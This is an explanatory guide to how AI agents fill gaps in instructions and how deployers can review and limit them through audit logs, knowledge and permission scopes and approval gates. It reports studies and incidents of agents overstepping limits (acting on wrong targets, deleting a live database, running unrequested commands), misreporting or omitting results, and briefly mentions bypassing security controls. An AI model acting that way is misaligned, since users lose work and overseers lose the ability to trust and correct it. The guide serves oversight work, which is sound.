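# Reviewing What AI Agents Decide on Their Own: Audit Logs, Knowledge Scopes and Approval of Proposed Changes

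## What an agent decides without being told

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches databases and sends messages until it produces a closing message for the user. People usually describe the task in a sentence or two, so the agent decides most of the details itself, often without mentioning that it made a choice. The deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work, is still responsible for those choices. Deployers can control or review these choices in several ways, from restricting what the agent may access to reading the records afterwards, but each takes time or makes the agent less useful.

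An unstated decision is a choice that the agent's instructions neither settle nor clearly leave to the agent. Making such a decision is gap-filling, a term contract lawyers use for a court supplying what an agreement omits.

### The model, the harness and the loop

The model is the trained network that reads and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which assembles what the model reads, runs the tools, asks for permission where the settings require it, and keeps records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the machine. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and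 queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, such as one saying that it has added the file the user wanted.

The model writes that closing message itself. The harness does not compile it from the calls it ran, so the model also decides what to include when the instruction doesn't specify it.

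Some choices come from the harness. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, warns users that the agent may follow a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to saved code changes, because the harness inserted it. When a long conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary. Detailed instructions from early on may be lost, which can leave the agent to decide questions the user had already answered.

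### Why no instruction settles everything

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, trace the problem to ordinary speech, in which people rely on shared context and expect the listener to infer unstated constraints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

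Longer instructions help only up to a point, partly because the user may not have the missing answer. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes underexpressed intent, where the user has a specific answer in mind but has not stated it, from indeterminate intent, where no answer exists yet. More careful writing helps only with underexpressed intent. Other questions arise during the work, when a tool returns something unexpected, such as two records for one customer with different contract dates. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same limit in the company's own rules, comparing them to a written constitution that cannot anticipate every case.

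Developers want models to fill gaps in their instructions. OpenAI reasons that confirming every step would often be impractical, and asks its models to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average reasonable person. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent guidance, calls for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and for a question when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Both policies are weak where they rely on the model to notice ambiguity. If one reading seems obvious to the model, it has no reason to ask.

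Decent evidence suggests that plausible readings are often right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were almost perfect when the term was commercially normal. When it was idiosyncratic, they were right about 60% of the time, still more often than any human group. A contract holds far more evidence about its missing parts than a one-line instruction does, so these percentages probably do not apply to agents. But agents may well show the same pattern, guessing well where a firm follows common practice and less well where it has its own habits.

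### One instruction, twelve decisions

An example is a small firm whose financial year begins on 1 February. On 16 November 2026, the owner tells the firm's assistant, an agent with access to the customer database and the email account: "Clean up the customer list and write to everyone whose contract lapses this quarter." The assistant finishes in a few minutes, making twelve unstated decisions of five kinds.

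| Kind of decision | What the instruction left open | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants done | What "clean up" covers | Merged duplicates, kept inactive customers |
| | What the letter is for | Invited customers to renew |
| Which object the user means | Which customer list | Used the database, ignored the bookkeeper's spreadsheet |
| | What counts as a duplicate | Treated two records with one email address as duplicates |
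| | Which quarter | Took the calendar quarter, October to December |
| | Whether to include customers in a dispute with the firm | Included them |
| How far to go | Whether merging deletes the older record | Deleted it |
| | Whether to send the letters or leave drafts | Sent them |
| By what means | Which email template to use | Picked the most recently edited one |
| | Where to look up the end of a contract | Read the database field, opened no signed contracts |
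| What to report back | How much to tell about the merges | Gave a number and no list |
| | Whether to mention letters that failed to arrive | Left them out |

Most of these decisions are reasonable, and several cause harm only in combination. For example, the merge turns two business partners who share an office email address into one customer. Because the assistant also deleted the older record, nobody can easily separate them again.

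*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on operations work such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back releases. It varies how clearly each instruction states the action, how uniquely it identifies the target, and the action's "blast radius", meaning how much it affects and how hard it is to undo. These are close to the questions of what the user wants, which object they mean and how far to go. The paper matches them to the action, the object and the environment, the three things that a standard access-control model from NIST, the US standards institute, takes into account besides who is making the request.

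The motivating case is a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The instruction did not confine it to that environment, and it deleted the live database and the backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

Choices of means are harder to classify because users delegate many of them on purpose. Anthropic tells its users that they need not specify which files to read or which commands to run, and a user who takes that advice has openly delegated those choices. The email template is different because customers will read the result. Askell and colleagues call preferences of this sort "background desiderata", meaning standards that people hold but might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as the wish that a programmer's assistant keep to the programming language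 already in use.

Agents also decide on their own where to look up a fact. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find the right note or record but act on a guess about its contents or format instead of reading it. In this way, an agent can make an unstated decision about something it could have checked.

What to report back is a separate kind of decision because it determines whether anyone learns of the others. The firm's assistant, for example, flagged none of its twelve decisions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user who delegates a task also gives the agent discretion when it interprets and plans the work, when it picks its actions, and when it describes the outcome. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts what agents do about missing information into five responses. The agent may ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and flag its assumptions,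 go ahead without flagging them, or silently drop the part that depended on the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a coarser scheme for research agents, in which the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised the gap. The last category can include agents that noticed the gap and kept quiet, since from outside they look the same as agents that never noticed it.

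### What a list of tool calls leaves out

The assistant's tool calls, slightly simplified, look like this:

```
find_duplicates(match="email")            -> 23 pairs
merge_records(pairs=23, keep="newest")    -> done
find_contracts(ends_from="2026-10-01",
               ends_to="2026-12-31")      -> 41 customers
send_email(to=41, template="renewal_v3")  -> 39 delivered, 2 failed
```

Its closing message reports that it has merged 23 duplicates and written to the customers whose contracts lapse this quarter.

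Every line of the list is accurate. The two dates in the third call look like facts about the task, because nothing marks them as one of two possible readings of "this quarter". *How Systems Treat Intent* points out that a wrong inference looks the same as a correct one if nobody asks the user. The firm's own quarter runs from 1 November to 31 January, so customers whose contracts end in January got no letter, and customers whose contracts ended in October were invited to renew contracts that had already expired. A reviewer has to have the other reading in mind already to spot the error. The closing message makes that less likely because it repeats the owner's phrase, "this quarter", which the owner will read as they originally meant it.

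The assistant's decision to include customers in a dispute is even harder to find. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that remove information from otherwise complete tasks, distinguishes ambiguous information, which allows several readings, from missing information. "This quarter" is ambiguous, but the assistant's reading of it shows in the dates it used. Information about disputes is missing from the instruction, so the decision to include those customers shows only as the absence of a filter. A finished task is also little evidence that the agent decided correctly, since agents in the *AM-Bench* runs that weren't given a restriction mostly completed the work but broke the restriction along the way.

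A reviewer who can see the model's reasoning might find the quarter mentioned there. In Codex, according to Bolin, the user's machine receives a short summary of the reasoning and the rest in encrypted form.

A trace is easy to confuse with an audit log. A trace is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. According to its documentation, Claude Code, for instance, saves each trace to a plain text file on the user's computer and can run any command that the user could run. This suggests that it could also alter the file unless something prevents it. An audit log is a lasting record outside the agent's control, from which other people can reconstruct what the agent did and on whose authority.

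Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for such logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*, written when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They wanted governments, companies and the public to know where, why, how and by whom agents were being used, and they assessed three measures. Agent identifiers show the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring flags or stops problematic behaviour as it happens. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what went wrong. By "deployer" they meant the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, so the small firm would be a user in their terms. They did not urge immediate adoption, mainly because detailed records of an agent's activity also document its user's life. Identifiers have since come into partial use, and the AI Agent Index's *Claude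 Code* entry lists three names that identify Anthropic's web traffic.

These measures were not designed to catch a misread quarter. An identifier would show the customers that software wrote to them. A monitor works best on clear rules, and the assistant did not break any. An activity log would preserve the two dates, though Chan and colleagues also allowed for logs of an agent's internal reasoning, which might contain more. In a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan added that information reduces risk only if somebody has a process for acting on it. Mittal and colleagues similarly complain that today's traces list events in order but leave the user to work out how those events relate to the delegated task.

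A decision record addresses that complaint one choice at a time. It is a log entry that gives the question, the option taken, the alternatives, the basis and the effect. For the quarter, the entry might record that the agent had to decide which quarter was meant, and chose the calendar quarter, October to December, over the firm's financial quarter, November to January. It would also record that the agent relied on common usage without consulting a company calendar, and that the choice determines who receives a letter. An owner could correct that in seconds. Getting the entry written is difficult because an agent can't record a decision it didn't notice making.

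### Where a deployer can step in

A deployer can limit the agent in advance with two kinds of scope. The system enforces a permission scope, which might allow the agent to merge records but never delete them. A knowledge scope lists the sources the agent may rely on and what to do when they don't contain an answer. The deployer can also have the agent ask before acting, so that it checks with the owner about the quarter before running the search. The agent can propose changes before applying them, with an approval gate that holds the merges and the letters until a person, a rule or another model approves them. The deployer can also record what the agent did and check it afterwards against the log, as well as the closing message.

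Using all four on every decision would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, 276 reports concerned agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 concerned agents that asked when they should have proceeded without asking. People post about what annoyed them most, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often either happens. OpenAI says that too many confirmations can train users to approve everything.

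The twelve decisions also call for different treatment. A permission scope can stop the assistant from deleting records, and nobody has to think about it again. To know which quarter is meant, the assistant must either ask or have a company calendar in its knowledge scope. The owner would probably notice a bad template at a glance in a draft, but would notice customers in a dispute only if the draft listed the recipients and the owner remembered which of them were in one. Only a check after sending can find the two letters that failed to arrive.

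## Measuring how often agents guess and what they get wrong

Whether these controls are worth the effort depends on how often an agent guesses and how often its guesses are wrong. Controlled tests can measure both, but only on tasks where researchers have already fixed the right answer. Studies of users cover the work people actually delegate, but their counts are much less precise. Neither gives deployers a rate they can apply to their own agents, so they eventually have to sample their own runs.

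### A test with known answers

Ji and colleagues built their benchmark of operations work, UnderSpecBench, from 69 families of tasks. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's own documentation. Within a family, the wording varies the action, the target and the blast radius by fixed levels:

- **Intent**, with four levels. The clearest states the action in full. The vaguer ones strip out context and add hints that the system is live.
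- **Target**, with four levels, from a unique name down to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **Reach**, or blast radius, with two levels. The wording places the same operation either on a contained surface or on a shared or production one.

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 variants per family and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across the 32 variants in a family, so a difference in behaviour must come from the wording.

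Each run takes place in a sealed container. Afterwards a script compares the state of the system before and after, using a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. The script sets three values for each run *r*. *I* is 1 if the agent performed the intended safe action on the intended object. *W* is 1 if it acted on some other object. *O* is 1 if it did more than the task needed. If the task is to delete one abandoned branch, an agent that deletes a colleague's branch has hit a wrong target. An agent that deletes the right branch with a needlessly destructive command has overscoped. Over *N* runs, the rates are:

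$$\text{Safe success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r I_r(1-W_r)(1-O_r)$$

$$\text{Wrong target} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r W_r \qquad \text{Overscope} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r O_r$$

A run is an overstep if *W* or *O* is 1, and both are 1 in many runs. Every run in which the agent acts is either a safe success or an overstep.

Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of harness and model, with all confirmation prompts switched off. OpenCode is a coding harness that accepts models from different companies.

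| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
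| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Ji and colleagues found that agents crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. Their abstract gives a higher figure, 55.8–67.8%, which counts only the runs in which the agent acted, as the body of the paper makes clear.

Four of the five pairings overstepped at nearly the same rate when they acted, and differed mainly in how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost never stopped, so it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. A deployer who counted only correctly finished tasks would have picked it.

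The vagueness of the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one, and wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Part of that drop follows from the design, since an agent that acts on "the old one" needs luck to pick the right object. The more telling result is that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, down from 70.9% with a named one. Vague intent mattered less, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can often work out what to do when they know exactly which object the user means.

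Reach had little effect on how often agents acted or succeeded. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested a contained system and 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or live one, and their success rate once they acted was almost the same. The test of reach was weaker because it had only two levels, but all five pairings showed similarly little difference. On this evidence, warning an agent in the prompt that a system is live is unlikely to make it more careful.

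Overscope rates varied with the kind of system. On tasks that change one bounded thing, such as a file or a ticket, they ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the area. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, although the last figure comes from few task families. Changes in these last two areas pass through shared settings, so an edit meant for one service can affect others.

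### When agents stopped to ask

An agent that doesn't act may have asked a useful question or simply stopped. Ji and colleagues had a language model sort such runs into asking, refusing and deferring. Deferring covers runs in which the agent only analysed, planned or reported a dry run. A human annotator checked 100 of the labels, agreed with 85 and found seven unclear. Agents refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs.

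How often agents asked depended on the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its developer's harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it deferred in 25.7%. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they did not test this by adding or removing such a tool.

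Huang and colleagues found a similar spread in *AM-Bench*, where they ran five models in each of four harnesses. The average rate of asking was 26.6% in one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. The choice of model cannot explain that gap because they ran the same five models in every harness.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intent became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that when the target is vague, the agent can see a list of candidates and ask which one the user means, but vague intent gives it nothing so specific to ask about.

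### How far the figures carry over

UnderSpecBench is a hard test of unsupervised agents, and its rates probably overstate what a careful deployer would see. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger ones have come out since. Many deployers keep confirmation prompts on, which would stop some of these actions. The containers hold real versions of light tools such as git but simulate heavier services. They also lack the colleagues and working habits that a real operator would rely on to work out which branch is "the old one". The scoring accepts only one correct action per task, so it may mark down a defensible alternative.

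The averages also give equal weight to all 32 variants, though nobody knows how often real instructions resemble each one. Instructions from a team that always names the exact object would fall near the clear end of the scale. Even there, agents crossed a boundary in about a third of the runs in which they acted, partly because those runs include instructions with vague intent.

Newer models guess less often when a tool's output signals that a request is ambiguous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents instructions such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fitted the name. On average, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the search tool listed both reservations. That rose to 54% when the tool showed only one but reported a total of two, although a second search would have shown the other.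 Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never went ahead in either case.

The newest models did no better than the old ones when the tool returned the first match with no sign of another. They acted in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record fits or two, any agent is equally likely to act before its first question in both cases. A better model can't fix this, so either the lookup tool has to change or the agent has to ask every time.

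Zhao and colleagues also tried this in tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. When the lookup returned the second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth.

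The earlier agents caught some of the user's false claims but trusted others. When the user wrongly described a record as empty, and the search result showed that something belonged to it, agents mostly noticed. They went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no such claim. When the user wrongly said that only one record fitted the description, agents went ahead in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without that claim. They seem to have checked claims about the record they were about to change and trusted claims about other records.

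### Gaps that leave no visible failure

An agent's measured success depends heavily on what its instructions leave out. With full instructions, agents in *AM-Bench* completed 77.0% of tasks and followed the rules in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions omitted the goal, completion fell to 13.8%, which any user would notice. When they omitted the restrictions, completion was 77.5%, but only 4.7% of runs followed the rules, and no run both completed the task and followed the rules.

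The 4.7% comes from scoring agents against rules that nobody gave them, so it measures how often their ordinary way of working happens to satisfy those rules, rather than disobedience.

Outside software, too, work on an incomplete instruction can look sound. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* first examined what people leave out of their questions, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes cited reports. The junior researchers reworded a question after reading the answer 203 times, and 176 of those rewordings added missing information, most often the question's scope. The study then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the incomplete questions to three research agents.

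The answers covered less of what the full question asked for, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not have revealed that a report answered a broader question than the one intended. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went on. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. This may only mean that agents notice the worst gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong. Readers can at least see and correct an assumption when the agent states it.

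### What users report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 4,367 such posts, describing 6,623 separate failures. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and called the result MANDATE.

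The most common failure was running on without making progress, which accounted for 15.4% of the failures. The next most common were ignoring instructions (13.0%), departing from an expected or agreed plan (11.5%) and falsely reporting what the agent had done (10.3%). Work outside the task made up 7.5%.

Like the counts of agents that asked too little or too much, these percentages are not rates of occurrence. A rate needs a count of all the runs in which the failure could have happened, and Reddit has no such count. A failure also enters the data only if a user notices it and then decides to write about it. If failure *k* happens *f* times, users notice it with probability *s*, and those who notice post about it with probability *t*, then its expected share of the posted failures is roughly:

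$$\text{share}_k = \frac{f_k\, s_k\, t_k}{\sum_j f_j\, s_j\, t_j}$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents contact the wrong customer 1,000 times, users notice one case in ten, and one in a hundred of those who notice posts about it, which produces one post. If agents also get stuck in a loop 100 times, every user notices, and one in twenty posts about it, there will be five posts about loops. The rarer failure then looks five times as common. The language model also makes errors. Compared with human labels, it found about two thirds of the failures, though 95% of those it flagged were real.

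Mittal and colleagues checked the posts against a survey of 73 experienced users. Each user read short scenarios for five of the failure categories and said which failures they had experienced. The ranking by Reddit posts had essentially no correlation with the ranking by users' experience (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the posted failures, but 13 of the 16 users who rated that category had experienced it.

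The same users rated each failure for severity and for how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they expected more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking and misreporting what the agent did were all rated severe and hard to notice. If those expectations are right, complaints underrepresent the most serious failures. The ratings are opinions about scenarios, though, from 14 to 17 people per category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, but those who missed a failure could not report having experienced it.

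Direct observation avoids some of these problems, because the observer sees every prompt. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 developers at Microsoft use the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers worked on 33 open issues in projects they knew and sent the agent 269 prompts. About half of the prompts did not ask for code changes, but the agent changed code after 38% of those. It also ran terminal commands after 10% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any.

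Unsolicited actions can be welcome, and one developer was pleased that the agent had anticipated the next step. Terminal commands caused more trouble. Developers interrupted the agent in 61% of the responses that included commands and 21% of those that did not. One developer lost the test log they were reading when the agent started new tests, and another gave up on an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the working environment. The 38% is unlikely to hold today because the model is old and most of the developers were new to such agents. The method still works, and Kumar and colleagues could compute a true rate because they knew how many prompts had given the agent an opportunity to take unsolicited actions.

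### Correct work that users regret

An agent can also do a task well and still leave the user wishing it had asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated on scales from 1 to 5 the result and how much they would have wanted the agent to ask before acting.

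One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and OpenClaw sent it without showing a draft. The students gave the result a fairly good 3.70 for success, but their average rating for wanting to be asked was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a concern. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review, which the instruction had not addressed.

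High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Pochampally and colleagues designed the task of choosing which version of an assignment to hand in as the most consequential, yet the students' wish to be asked was only 2.40 when the agent made that choice. This may be because they could check the choice before acting on it, whereas the email had already reached someone else. But the two tasks differ in other ways too, and every student did them in the same order, so the study can't isolate the cause. In the scheduling task, eight students remarked on a file that the agent had saved without telling them.

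The owner of a task may agree with a decision and still object that the agent made it alone, so measuring only whether the agent chose correctly misses part of the problem.

### A baseline from a deployer's own runs

A deployer can get a usable estimate from its own records in about a day:

1. **Draw past runs at random** from everything the agent did in some period, including runs that nobody complained about. Memory is a poor substitute. Only half of the people in Mittal and colleagues' survey could describe a specific failure before seeing the scenarios.
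2. **List the unstated decisions in each run.** Someone reads the instruction beside the trace and asks of each step whether the instruction settled it. The five kinds of decision in the customer-list example can serve as a checklist. Decisions that leave no line in the trace take other methods to find, so the first list will be too short.
3. **Have the task's owner mark each decision.** The owner is the person who gave the instruction or who answers for the result. They first say what they would have chosen, ideally before they see what the agent chose or how it turned out. They then mark the agent's choice as one they would have made, one they would have made differently, or one they don't care about. A separate mark shows whether they would have wanted the agent to ask.
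4. **Count the marks by kind of decision**, and note which of the unwanted choices would be hard to undo.

Suppose the small firm draws 20 of the 300 runs that its assistant completed since August. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of decision | Listed | Owner would have decided differently | Of those, hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants done | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Which object the user means | 30 | 9 | 3 |
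| How far to go | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| By what means | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| What to report back | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **140** | **21** | **6** |

The owner would have made 21 of the 140 decisions differently (15%), so a reviewer would have to read about seven decisions, on average, to find one to correct. Those 21 fell in nine of the 20 runs, which means 45% of the finished tasks contained at least one choice the owner didn't want.

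The breakdown is more useful than either total. Choices of means make up 50 of the decisions but only two of the unwanted ones, so the firm gains little from reviewing them. Choices about the object and about how far to go make up another 50, and they include 14 of the unwanted decisions and all six that are hard to undo. Suppose the owner would also have wanted to be asked about 12 decisions, five of which the agent got right. A count of errors would leave out those five.

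Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. Decisions within one run tend to go wrong together, so the firm should base its margin of error on the 20 runs, not the 140 decisions. For nine runs out of 20, a standard 95% interval is about 26% to 66%. For 45 runs out of 100, it would narrow to between 36% and 55%.

Measuring rare failures requires a different sample. If none of the 20 runs contains a payment to the wrong person, as many as 14% of all runs could still contain one. The firm can draw extra runs from those that sent, deleted or paid for something, and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

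The baseline also goes out of date. The asking rates in UnderSpecBench and *AM-Bench* suggest that a new harness can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, so the firm should repeat the measurement whenever the harness changes. It should not read much into small differences, because a fall from nine runs in 20 to six could easily be chance.

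## Limiting what the agent may know and do

In the small firm's invented baseline, all six unwanted decisions that were hard to undo were about which object the owner meant or how far the agent should go. A deployer can settle many decisions like these before the agent starts by limiting what it may know (its knowledge scope) and what it may do (its permission scope).

### Writing a knowledge scope

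Besides listing the permitted sources, a knowledge scope should rank them in case they disagree and require the agent to name a source for each choice. The firm's version might look like this:

```
Sources, and what each one settles
  Owner's instruction   the task itself
  Company calendar      quarters, financial year
  Signed contracts      end dates, renewal terms
  Customer database     names, addresses, status
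  Dispute list          customers to leave out of mailings

Do not rely on
  bookkeeper's spreadsheet, owner's personal email,
  earlier conversations

If two sources disagree
  use the one listed for that kind of fact,
  and report the disagreement

For every choice that affects a customer
  name the source and the entry in it

If no source gives an answer
  who gets a letter, who counts as a duplicate:  ask
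  wording and layout of a draft:                 assume, and mark it
  missing contract:                              skip that customer, and report it
```

The ranking of sources depends on the kind of fact because no source is best for everything. A signed contract is more reliable for its own end date, but the database probably has the customer's newer address.

If the agent names its source, the reviewer has something to check, although this doesn't prove that the source determined the choice. What the agent should do when it can't find an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would notice it in time. If the question is only how to word a draft, the agent can make an assumption and mark it, because the owner will read the draft anyway. *Governance and trust*, Slack's guide for people who build agents, likewise recommends sourced answers and a defined fallback for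 when the agent can't answer.

A list of sources doesn't help with a decision the agent doesn't notice it is making, such as how the assistant interpreted "this quarter". The scope should therefore contain the answers to questions the agent has already got wrong, such as "a quarter means a financial quarter; the current one ends on 31 January". The baseline sample provides a list of these questions.

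The system can enforce part of a knowledge scope. Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, checks document permissions at every retrieval. If it cannot evaluate them, it returns no documents, according to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*. The check works only for document collections that an administrator created with permissions switched on. It controls only what the agent can see, and can't make the agent give the contract priority over the database.

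### When the sources give no answer

An agent with a rule to ask or stop may still go ahead. According to *EARS* (2026), AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of unanswerable questions, showed that even strong reasoning models often answer when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on agents that can act. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated work systems, with the tasks in each pair identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or a record that contradicts another. The agent should carry out the first task, and refuse or ask a question in the second. It passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

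The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, agents went ahead with 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of the others. They passed 67% of pairs when the problem was inadequate tools, about 51% when a detail was missing, and 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. In one conflict, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024 and the registry gave 2025. A ranking of sources might help in such cases, because the agent could look up which source to trust instead of having to judge. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they compared models rather than instructions.

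When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it, so more access to information would not have helped in those runs. Agents were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only required a report, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that warnings about live systems had little effect. The models in *AgentAbstain* are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 family, which did much better in Zhao and colleagues' tests when a tool's output signalled the ambiguity.

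Seven models cancelled a flight before reporting that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A rule telling an agent when to stop is more useful if it also requires the agent to finish its lookups before changing anything.

### Setting a permission scope

An agent's permission scope usually starts from the user's own access. When someone asks Amazon Quick to do something, it acts with that person's credentials and can reach only what they can. AWS explains that scheduled workflows instead run on a service-level credential, with nobody present to watch, and can reach anything that credential permits, regardless of who created the workflow.

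An agent should have no more access than its user, and only as much as its task needs, a principle called least privilege. An assistant with the full access of a firm's owner, for example, could delete every customer. Slack recommends giving agents narrow access by default and widening it only when a user or administrator explicitly chooses to. AWS lets administrators block new AI features until someone allows them, so a product update can't extend what the agent may do without approval.

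Reading and writing should use separate credentials. Liu and colleagues sorted the 541 tools in their benchmark by whether they look something up, verify something or change something, and only 176 were in the last group. A deployer can sort its own tools the same way, give the agent a read-only credential for lookups, and keep the credential for changes in the harness, which uses it only for calls that the rules allow. If the assistant then misreads the quarter, it produces a wrong list of customers, but no letter goes out.

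The separation also protects against hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page. AWS points out that such an attack needs an agent that can both read outside content and take a consequential action, so limiting either ability reduces the risk.

### Sorting the work into three lists

Together, the two scopes give three lists: what the agent may decide alone, what it may only propose, and what it must never do. Most choices about how to do the task can go on the first list, since the owner rarely disagreed with them in the firm's baseline. Choices about which customers to include, or whether to send something, belong on the second. The third is for actions that this task never requires and would do serious harm.

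| List | In the customer-list task | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | Search the database, open signed contracts | Read-only credential |
| | Look for possible duplicates | Read-only credential |
| | Pick a template and write drafts | Email access that covers drafts only |
| Propose | Merge two records | Harness holds the write credential until someone approves |
| | Send the letters | Harness holds the sending credential until someone approves |
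| Never do | Delete a customer record | Credential has no right to delete |
| | Write to a customer in a dispute | Email tool checks recipients against the dispute list |
| | Read the owner's personal email | Credential covers only the firm's mailbox |
| | Offer a discount | Wording only |

The last column shows the deployer which limits are written in the agent's instructions but not enforced by any setting. The rule about discounts is one of them. No permission setting can detect a discount in a letter, so the owner has to catch it in the drafts. The rule about disputes would be another if the owner only remembered the firm's disputes and nobody recorded them.

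Enforcing a limit may require changing the tools. The assistant's original merge deleted the older record, so a credential without permission to delete would make merging fail. The firm needs a merge that archives the older record instead.

These lists can't cover what the agent must report back, because permission to report something doesn't make the agent report it. The harness can do some of the reporting. It already has the result of each email, so it can add the two failed deliveries to the closing message.

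### How well written limits hold

Many software projects keep rules for coding agents in a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents follow these rules by matching 621 versions of such files with 6,541 code changes by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 real projects.

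A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and classified 6,552 of them as explicit, feasible and checkable from the resulting code. For each of these, a second model wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten test cases. The researchers kept a script if it passed at least two test cases and its results largely matched another script's. That left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one code change.

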